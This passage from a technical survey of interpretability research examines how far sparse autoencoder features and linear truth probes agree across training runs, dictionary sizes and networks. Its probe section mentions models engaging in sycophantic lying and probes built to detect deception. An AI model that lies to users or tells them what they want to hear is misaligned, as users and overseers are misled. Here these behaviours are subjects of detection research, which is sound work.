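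A random network can produce such features because it still gives each word a consistent vector. A feature that is active only on one word is easy to describe and recognise. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

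Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and added the stability measure. Some features of the random network again had descriptions that scored highly. But few of its features reappeared across seeds, and this was true over a wide range of matching thresholds, while a large group of the trained network's features did reappear.

Both networks had the same architecture and processed text in the same way, and the autoencoders had the same settings. Agreement between runs therefore can't be merely a by-product of the autoencoder or the text, and the stable features must reflect something that GPT-2 acquired in training. That could be any strong regularity in the activations, so the result doesn't prove that each stable feature is a concept. The experiment also weakens the case for the unshared features. The description of the Supreme Court feature may be accurate, but features from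 a network that has learned nothing about courts can have descriptions that are accurate in the same way.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

The size researchers choose for a dictionary affects which features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be broken down further. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

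The first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilds the activations more accurately, the added feature carried information that was missing. If accuracy falls, the information was already there and the combined dictionary now represents it twice.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger one, 657 features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with every feature in the smaller one. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar feature in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, is active on words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, so together they carried information it lacked.

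The experiment also tests the 0.7 threshold. When features were added one at a time, 628 of the 657 below the threshold reduced the error, as they should if the threshold works. Of the 879 above it, 598 increased the error, but 281 reduced it. A cosine similarity above 0.7 is therefore a fairly unreliable sign that two features carry the same information. For the Gemma dictionaries, Leask and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.4.

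Their second method treats the feature directions of a large dictionary as data and trains another sparse autoencoder on them. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The second autoencoder explained 55% of the variation among 49,152 feature directions using 2,304 features of its own. These resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about that size, so a large dictionary consists partly of combinations of the features in a small one.

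Agreement looks higher when measured only by how many of a smaller dictionary's features also appear in a larger one. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared two dictionaries, one twice the size of the other, for a network trained on molecules. In the first layer, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a counterpart in the larger with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In deeper layers, the share was 55–65%.

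Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of features and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. This counts against the hope of finding a network's concepts with one dictionary. It is weaker evidence against natural abstractions, because "Einstein" and "scientist" can both be natural concepts even if a dictionary has room for only one of them.

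### The price of agreement

Researchers can make runs agree more, but they usually have to give something up. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU, an alternative to TopK, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Training method | Features active at a time | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
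|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| L1 | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

L1 training almost eliminates unstable features, but it leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11% for TopK at similar sparsity. It doesn't guarantee agreement, either. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained three L1 dictionaries on each of several small networks that solve physics equations, and matched features had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Those dictionaries were not very sparse, with 15–28% of their features active at once.

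Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights in the autoencoder. On Pythia 70M, this raised the share of features that met the strict matching rule from under 2% to about 35%. But the 35% covers only features that survived training, which numbered 1,699 of 16,384 in the configuration they examined most closely. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by choosing a smaller dictionary, though they didn't train one of that size to check.

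A milder change is to let features have negative strengths, so that a single feature can represent two opposite directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs a separate feature for each. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, found that allowing negative strengths raised the average similarity of matched features on Pythia 160M from 0.81 to 0.87 and increased the reconstruction error by about 7%.

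They also checked whether matched features were active on the same inputs, which a comparison of directions doesn't reveal. In ordinary TopK dictionaries, the sets of features that two runs used for an input overlapped by only 40%, compared with 63% for signed features. Nelson and colleagues proved that even two identical dictionaries can describe the same activation vector with different features and equal accuracy, much as one vector could stand for either dark red or salmon when the three colour directions were fixed. Two dictionaries can therefore contain the same features and still give different descriptions of what the network represents at a given moment.

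More computing time can also make dictionaries more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. This is more informative than the rise in reproducibility, which is bound to happen when features are selected for it. During the final training, however, some features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstructing the activations.

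### One network, many decompositions

Runs can disagree even when there is a correct list of features. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained dictionaries with room for 160. The known features had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with their best matches in a dictionary, but the similarity between two dictionaries was only 0.77. Each run had largely recovered the known features, but the runs used their spare capacity differently. Retraining the dictionary can't settle whether Llama 3 8B has such a list, because the mismatch between runs might come from spare capacity, from groups of features that share a region of activation space, or from concepts that don't correspond to single directions.

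Each of these comparisons between seeds used one network, so the mismatches show that the dictionary training procedure doesn't pick out a single decomposition, not that two networks learned different concepts. They also provide a baseline for comparing different networks. If two dictionaries of one network share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between the dictionaries of two networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

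## Why dictionaries disagree

Retraining a dictionary on an unchanged network gives a partly different list of features, possibly for at least four reasons. The runs may use different axes within the same region of activation space. The network may store some concepts along curves, which each run divides differently. The dictionary may have too few features, or use too few at a time, to list the network's concepts separately. Or the network may not contain a definite list of features at all. Several of these could be true of one network, and they have quite different consequences for natural abstractions.

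### Different axes for the same region

Suppose a network represents many rare features, such as particular word beginnings, in one region of activation space. Many sets of directions would let a sparse autoencoder reconstruct every point in that region, and two such sets can have no directions in common, as the Hadamard rotation showed. Sparsity often determines which set the autoencoder learns, but it has much less influence when many features share a few dimensions, because a handful of well-spread directions can then reconstruct almost any point in the region.

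Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such a region in their GPT-2 dictionaries. They took one run's unstable features, found the $r$-dimensional subspace that fitted them best, and measured how much of another run's unstable features lay inside it:

$$\text{overlap}_{a\to s}(r) = \frac{\lVert P_a X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here the columns of $X_s$ are the unstable feature directions from run $s$, $P_a$ projects them onto the subspace from run $a$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ sums the squared entries. The overlap is 1 if run $a$'s subspace contains every unstable feature of run $s$. On average, a subspace from another run fitted a run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own best subspace. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions worked about as well on other runs.

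The region is not small, though. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions a set of directions uses. It equals $n$ if the directions spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, and is lower if they are concentrated in some of those dimensions. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable ones. A random 450-dimensional subspace would contain about 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap was bound to occur. Features that were mostly noise could also be concentrated in the same region in every run, because the activations vary more in some directions than others.

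Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to show that a shared subspace can make features unstable. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although all 20 were real features of the data.

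That figure is surprisingly low. At the usual threshold of 0.7 cosine similarity, two features match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, a range that covers a quarter of the circle in a plane. If each run had placed ten features in the plane at random, a feature from one run would have had a match in another about 95% of the time. The runs must have placed very few features in the plane, or learned features that mix directions in the plane with directions outside it. So a free choice of axes probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, even in the toy model.

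The activations did contain evidence of the correct directions. Gerasimov and colleagues selected data points for which the autoencoder used exactly one unstable feature and subtracted the contributions of the reliable features. The remainders clustered around the true features, and the cluster centres matched those features much better than the autoencoder's directions had. But when the researchers held these better directions fixed and retrained the rest of the autoencoder, its reconstructions didn't improve, so the training objective didn't favour the correct directions.

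The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to make real features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a language model. GPT-2's unstable features are also less crowded than the toy model's. Its dictionaries have about 1,600 of them, or three to four for each dimension they effectively use, while the toy plane had ten per dimension. The roughly 8,500 stable features share at most 768 dimensions, which makes at least 11 per dimension. They are more crowded than the unstable ones, so crowding alone can't explain why features are unstable.

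### Concepts that lie on a curve

If a network arranges the days of the week around a circle, the natural unit is the circle rather than any direction through it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found many such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. They call them manifolds, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. They gave the model sentences that differed in a single quantity, such as "They are 30 years old" with different ages, and plotted the activations of a middle layer. Days formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved bowl.

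The shapes also affect what the model does. When Bhalla and colleagues moved its activations step by step along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" changed smoothly.

An autoencoder can represent a manifold in several ways. It captures the manifold if a fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it, with no more features than the dimensions the manifold occupies. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, two features are enough, because a circle occupies two dimensions. The features' strengths vary like the two coordinates of a point moving around the circle, with a constant added to keep them positive, so both features contribute to every day.

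A dictionary can instead tile the manifold, using different features for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the stretches barely overlap, for example when each day has its own feature. In dilution, many redundant features cover overlapping stretches and are active together. No small group of them accounts for the manifold's shape.

Two runs can disagree under any of these arrangements. Runs that capture a circle can choose different axes, as in any shared subspace. Runs that tile it can put the boundaries in different places or use different numbers of tiles, even if they reconstruct the circle equally well.

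Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Four shapes contributed to each data point. Autoencoders with very few active features shattered the shapes, those with a moderate number came closest to capturing them, and those with many diluted them.

Autoencoders of five designs were trained on Llama to count how many features it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as more features were added, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which is a sign of dilution. Individual features had a limited range. For example, some features for years were active only on years ending in a particular digit, while others covered a decade.

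They also compared different autoencoders trained on the same layer. The feature directions matched poorly, and so did the features' activity on random text. But on inputs from a single manifold, the autoencoders arranged the points in very similar ways. This fits the idea that dictionaries find the same concepts but divide them differently.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it may appear, because any two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations well must preserve most of the arrangement of the points, whether or not the network uses curves as units. The autoencoders also differed in design, so the result doesn't directly explain why two runs of the same design disagree. Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds would naturally cause such disagreement, but they didn't measure how much of it manifolds cause.

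Tiling also doesn't guarantee that features will fail to match. If a run covers a flat circle with four or more evenly spaced features, any direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. Tiling can explain unmatched features only if the tiles are very coarse, the curve bends through more dimensions, or the features mix in other content.

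Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model, which comes from physics, to find out which features belong together. It estimates how much one feature being active raises or lowers the chance that another is, given the activity of all the rest. Features that capture a manifold together make each other more likely to be active, while features that shatter it make each other less likely to be. This method correctly grouped the features in a test with three features each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between the features' directions did not, so comparing directions can miss that several features describe one concept. The method also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

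### The atomic theory

Dictionaries could also disagree even if every concept has its own direction. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a network has $M$ basic features, called atoms, and that every activation vector is an exact combination of at most $K$ atoms with positive strengths. They also assume that the directions of any $2K$ atoms are linearly independent by a clear margin, so each vector determines the strengths of its atoms.

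Their uniqueness theorem concerns any other dictionary that meets the same separation condition and also describes every vector exactly. The inputs have to include every combination of $K$ atoms, with sufficiently varied strengths. Then:

- No other dictionary can get by with fewer than $K$ features per input.
- A dictionary with $M$ features that uses at most $K$ at a time must be the original one in a different order.
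- A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must use at least $2K$ of them for some input.

The factor of two is easiest to see when $K=1$, where every vector lies along one of $M$ directions. A dictionary needs all $M$ directions to represent each vector with one feature, so a dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least two features for at least one vector.

Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word that cancels the sidewalk, whereas the word "tree" would be enough by itself. Situations that are varied enough therefore favour separate words. Peng and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why nearly all languages have words for things such as "river", "knee" and "to drink".

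This is close to what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs, because it gives a reason why anyone who describes a varied world concisely has little choice of concepts. But the theorem covers only one network's activations and doesn't show that another network has the same atoms.

Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every atom, and they describe activations only approximately. The recovery principle, the second main theorem, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from most to least common. Suppose a dictionary has $m$ features, uses $K$ at a time, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. It then contains a close match for atom $i$ whenever

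$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

The sum is the tail mass, the combined frequency of all atoms ranked below the first $m$. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary or the number of atoms, but nobody knows its value for real networks.

Suppose frequencies follow a power law in which $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. The tail mass beyond $m$ is then about $1/m$, with the same constant of proportionality, so the condition becomes $1/i^2 \ge C/m$, or $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Even if $C$ were as low as 1, a dictionary of 4,096 features would be certain to recover only the 64 most common atoms, and one of 131,072 features only the 362 most common. Larger dictionaries recover more atoms, starting with the most common. The theory doesn't determine what they do with their remaining features, so two runs can disagree about those without contradicting it.

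The guarantee also requires a power law with exponent $\alpha$ greater than 1, and it almost disappears when $\alpha$ is close to 1, because the number of atoms certain to be recovered grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. Word frequencies in ordinary text have an exponent close to 1, but the exponent for atoms is unknown. In simulations with known atoms, autoencoders recovered far more of them than the theorem guarantees.

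### Which features persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million embeddings. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. If dictionaries recover the most common atoms first, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.

Most features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries. The share was 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron when features were matched by direction, with the usual threshold of 0.7, and 60% and 66% when they were matched by activity. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

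Among Gemini dictionaries trained with different seeds, two with 4,096 features shared 87% of them, while two with 32,768 shared only 54%. But the number of shared features rose from about 3,600 to about 17,900. Wider dictionaries can therefore share a smaller fraction of their features, as Paulo and Belrose found, while sharing more features in total.

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different text will share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of text and found that any two shared 26–59% of their features. For principal component analysis (PCA), the overlap was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This low agreement shows that similar data alone don't produce matching directions.

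The comparison is a weaker test than it seems, because eight of the ten pairs of collections shared at least one dataset, and one collection contained all the others. PCA is also a weak baseline, since its directions must be at right angles to each other and can rotate freely wherever the data vary about equally in several directions.

### How features split and return

The persistence of features seems to conflict with the well-known phenomenon of feature splitting. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several specific features often replace a general one. In a related problem, feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific feature activates there instead.

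Peng and colleagues explain both with an example. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every cat or dog is also a pet. The activation vector for a cat is pet + cat, and the one for a dog is pet + dog. What the autoencoder learns depends on how many features it can spare for this family:

- With one feature, the best direction is a mixture, mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog". It is active on every pet but can't tell cats from dogs.
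- With two features, one can stand for pet + cat and the other for pet + dog. Both animals are now rebuilt exactly, but no feature is active on all pets.
- With three features, the autoencoder can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and a general pet feature returns.

The three-feature solution uses two features for each animal, while the two-feature solution uses one. So if training allows too few active features, the autoencoder may keep the combinations even when it has room for the atoms. Peng and colleagues call such combinations molecules. Molecules would also explain why Leask and colleagues could break down an Einstein feature into simpler parts.

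The theory makes an unusual prediction here, which is that general features lost to splitting should come back in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues found this for words that start with "a". The table gives the percentage of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best feature for "a" was active:

| Features in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
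| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of those words. Each pointed mainly in its own direction but also contained some of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general feature again covered nearly all the words, and the specific features remained.

The pattern extended beyond spelling. For both continents and countries, and for animal and plant groups at every level from kingdom to genus, the best single feature for a category was on average most accurate in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features.

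However, Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may come primarily from sparsity that is too tight, rather than from dictionary size. The larger dictionaries also used more features at a time, up to 128 compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip for "a" disappeared.

Correcting the sparsity doesn't necessarily make dictionaries agree more. Allowing 128 active features in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary lowered the share of its features that persisted in all larger dictionaries from 73% to 59%. GPT-2 dictionaries showed the same tendency. An autoencoder allowed too few active features may learn the same molecules every time, so high agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the atoms.

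### No separate features to find

All three explanations so far assume that the network contains definite units, whether directions or curves. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions this in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates the weak claim that networks represent some concepts as directions from the strong claim that such features are the basic units of everything a network represents and computes. The many interpretable directions researchers have found support the weak claim but are only modest evidence for the strong one.

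Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description is useful because an opponent can use it to plan to chase the queen around the board. But no line of code or entry in memory contains a rule about getting the queen out early. The tendency results from many calculations that serve other purposes.

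A network could have knowledge of this kind too. An autoencoder would still return a full dictionary, because it is trained to rebuild activations from a sparse set of directions, whether or not the network computes with them. Where no such set is special, there would be no single correct dictionary for different runs to converge on.

The evidence rules out an extreme version of this view, because the comparison with a random network showed that training makes some directions special. Smith's argument allows for that, since he accepts the weak claim. The idea that some of the network's knowledge has no features would be harder to refute. The GPT-2 features that stay unstable even after long training are compatible with this idea, but a free choice of axes could also produce them.

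If Smith is right, that counts against the idea that features are directions, but not against natural abstractions. The temperature of a gas is a property of all its molecules together, not of any one molecule or small group, and it is the standard example of a natural latent. The theorem about natural latents also doesn't require a separate variable for each concept.

However, the hypothesis is that learners come to use natural concepts, and the chess program probably doesn't use the concept of an early queen. Perhaps only the people watching it do. Even if a network does use a concept that has no feature, people may be unable to find that concept and point to it, and the prospect of doing so is what made the hypothesis attractive for alignment. Wentworth's early evidence, that networks have a neuron or direction for "tree", would also carry less weight if such directions were only part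 of what networks know.

### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations differ in what separate runs should have in common and in what would bring them closer together:

| Explanation | What runs should share | What should make them agree |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of axes | The subspace that unmatched features fill | An objective that favours particular axes |
| Curved concepts | Each input's position on the curve | Comparing groups of features instead of single ones |
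| Wrong size or sparsity | The most common features | A larger dictionary with suitable sparsity |
| No separate features | Little beyond an accurate reconstruction | Nothing, as long as the parts are directions |

The sharpest conflict is between curved concepts and the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues took 12 features for months from their largest Gemini dictionary and recorded how strongly each was active on all 366 dates. A plot based only on these strengths, not the feature directions, still showed a curve. They conclude that curves are not evidence against atoms, because a curve can result just from which atoms tend to be active together. Bhalla and colleagues would call the same 12 features tiles and regard the curve as the real unit.

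Temperature would be a better test than months, because language already divides the year at fixed points. If temperature features are atoms, large dictionaries trained with different seeds should place them at the same temperatures, and the number of features should eventually stop growing as dictionaries get larger. If they are tiles, their boundaries should shift from run to run, and larger dictionaries should keep dividing the curve into smaller pieces.

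The theorems can't settle this conflict, because the recovery principle assumes that the strengths of active atoms vary freely. When two features capture a circle, fixing the strength of one leaves at most two possible values for the other. The theorems also exclude the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' toy model, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. If a network packs its features that tightly, they may all exist without being covered by the atomic theory.

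Experiments on dictionary size are inconclusive too. As dictionaries grew, the unstable share fell at one layer of GPT-2, as the atomic theory would suggest, but rose at one layer of Pythia. Peng and colleagues also studied embeddings, which summarise a whole text in one vector, while Gerasimov, Bhalla and their colleagues studied activations inside language models, where each word or part of a word has its own vector. The atomic theory has not yet been tested in the same way on those activations.

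To measure how much each mechanism contributes, researchers would have to sort a single network's unmatched features by cause. They could train dictionaries of several sizes and sparsities on one layer, using many seeds for each. They could then check whether a larger dictionary contains each unmatched feature, whether the feature covers a stretch of a known curve, and whether a small group of features from another run can rebuild it. None of these studies ran all three checks.

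The answer would matter most for the claim that natural concepts form a discrete set. The atomic theory supports that claim, at least within a network, because it implies a fixed list. Curves are compatible with the claim if "day of the week" counts as one concept and the set contains whole curves. A free choice of axes is a bigger problem than curves if the axes are arbitrary in the network itself and not just in the autoencoder. In a region where that was true, nothing in the network would distinguish a gear's speed and temperature from any mixture of the two as the right axes. The toy model doesn't show that this happens, because it had 20 definite features that the autoencoder failed to find.

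## Probes, and features matched between different networks

The researcher chooses which concept a probe detects, so repeated runs can't produce different concepts, as they can with a sparse autoencoder. For the same reason, an accurate probe doesn't show that the network represents the chosen concept as a single concept. Suppose a network has one direction for rivers and another for Tuesdays. A linear probe could pick out texts that mention either by adding the two directions, but we wouldn't conclude that the network has the concept "river or Tuesday".

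### Two accurate probes with different directions

Even when the concept is fixed, the data may not determine its direction. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The horizontal coordinate is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the vertical coordinate is 1 for confident wording and −1 for hesitant wording. In the training data, 90% of the true statements are confident and 90% of the false ones are hesitant.

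One simple probe takes the difference between the class averages. The true statements average $(1, 0.8)$ and the false ones $(-1, -0.8)$, so its direction is $(1, 0.8)$. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With little or no penalty on large weights, its direction approaches $(1, 0)$, because the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly. The two directions are 39 degrees apart, but both probes classify every training statement correctly. The difference of means gives even a true but hesitant statement, at $(1, -1)$, a positive score of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

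The difference between them matters only on new data. If the wording is twice as hesitant, a true statement lies at $(1, -2)$, and the difference of means gives it a score of −0.6 and classifies it as false. Agreement between methods doesn't show that they detect only truth. If every true statement in the training data had been confident and every false one hesitant, both methods would have returned $(1, 1)$, a direction that partly detects confidence.

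*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) documents a real case of this kind. One probe was trained only on trials where the true answer was also the prescribed answer, so the two labels were identical. A second was trained on a mixture of trials. The second probe separated true from false almost perfectly where the first got them almost exactly backwards. Their directions were about 57 degrees apart, so the first probe had not simply found the right axis with the wrong sign.

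Directions can also differ because the best direction for reading a feature may not be the one the network uses to represent it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost at right angles. For example, if feature A lies along $(1, 0)$ and feature B is 8 degrees away, a probe for A that ignores B must be at right angles to B, which puts it 82 degrees from A. To recover A at full strength, the probe must also be about seven times as long as A's vector. The same paper shows that the discrepancy disappears if the probe and the feature's vector must both have lengths close to 1.

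### Control tasks

A probe with many adjustable weights can also score well by memorising. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. If a probe for parts of speech scores 97% on the real labels and 95% on random ones, its success is little evidence that the network represents grammar. Scores of 97% and 60% would be much stronger evidence. The gap between the two scores is called selectivity.

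High selectivity doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting a correlated property. In the example above, a probe that partly detects confidence would still do far better on truth than on random labels. High selectivity also doesn't show that training created the information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) discusses several theories which predict that linear probes do equally well on trained and random networks as the number of dimensions grows.

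Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses the information a probe detects. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to find a property's direction, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how the model's performance changed.

But interventions don't identify a unique direction either. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more polite. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour. This is possible whenever some directions have no effect on later layers, since adding them to a steering vector changes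 the vector but not the model's output.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Truth is the best-studied case, because a reliable truth probe could help detect when a model is lying. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic, to predict whether the language model Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe trained on one set usually worked poorly on the others. The exception was two general-knowledge sets, whose probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between them. When the researchers made each probe use only a few of the layer's 3,584 dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used.

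They concluded that truth is represented separately for each task. But "orthogonal" is too strong for cosines just under 0.5, since even 0.2 would be well above chance in 3,584 dimensions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because a probe trained on one kind of statement may not find it. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

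Probes for any of the five kinds worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to match what a user believes. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. However, a single probe trained on everything did about as well on each kind as a specialised probe. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that their jointly trained probe fell only slightly short of the specialised ones. The two groups disagree mostly about what these results imply.

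A successful joint probe doesn't prove that the network has a single concept either. Suppose the network represents factual truth on the horizontal axis and honesty towards users on the vertical axis, and each coordinate is zero when the other is in use. A probe along $(1, 1)$ would work for both, although the network has no variable that they share. Ying and colleagues suggest something like this to explain their steering results. Steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased Llama 3.1 8B's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

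They also found several general directions, each at right angles to the others. They trained a probe on all kinds of statement, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. The first direction was 85–100% accurate depending on the kind of statement, and the next few also did well on every kind. Two probes can therefore be at right angles and still detect the same property.

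### Comparing what probes do

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five types of probe for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, and interprets cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". They are different geometrically, but the probes may still give nearly the same answers. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights on the latter have almost no effect. Ying and colleagues therefore use a cosine that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

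$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs. Take the probes $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, and suppose that the data have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests nearly opposite probes, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.83.

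This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement is unsurprising, because if a probe works almost perfectly on a dataset, any probe whose outputs correlate strongly with it must also do well there. But the improvement means that a low ordinary cosine between two probes is poor evidence that the probes detect different concepts.

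Some disagreements remain even when one compares outputs. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". One would expect this if the probes detected whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, where the network had apparently combined this information with the negation.

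Probes could detect the truth of arithmetic statements only in later layers, so comparing two probes at the same layer may mean comparing a finished computation with an unfinished one. Probes may also differ less in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction became more consistent as models improved.

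The relation between kinds of truth also depends on what a model has been trained to do. Probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the chat-trained version. This fits Harwood's suspicion that goals influence how a learner organises its concepts, but the effect is modest, and the joint probe still worked in the chat model.

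Disagreement between probes can show that a label covers several properties, or that the training examples did not separate them. It would count against natural abstractions only if truth were one of the concepts that capable learners should share, and if no variable in the network corresponded to it. None of these experiments establishes that. They all test for a concept that people supplied, so they also can't show which concepts different networks learn on their own.

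### Two networks without common axes

Researchers have to compare features from separately trained networks to test the convergence claim directly. Cosine similarity between the raw directions doesn't help, because each network learns its own axes.

One way around this is to compare effects on something that both networks share. Wentworth tried this informally with two small image-generating networks trained on the same data. He chose inputs for which they produced nearly the same picture, then calculated how small changes to each input would alter the picture. The networks roughly agreed on how it could vary. Distant parts of a picture also depended on the same few directions in the input, and were close to independent once those were fixed, much as a natural latent requires. Wentworth regarded this as only a rough check of his theory. It also reveals little about the networks' insides,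 since two networks that imitate the same images well should vary them in similar ways however they work.

Researchers can match internal features between two networks by comparing when the features are active, fitting a map from one activation space to the other, or training one dictionary on both networks.

### Matching features by activity

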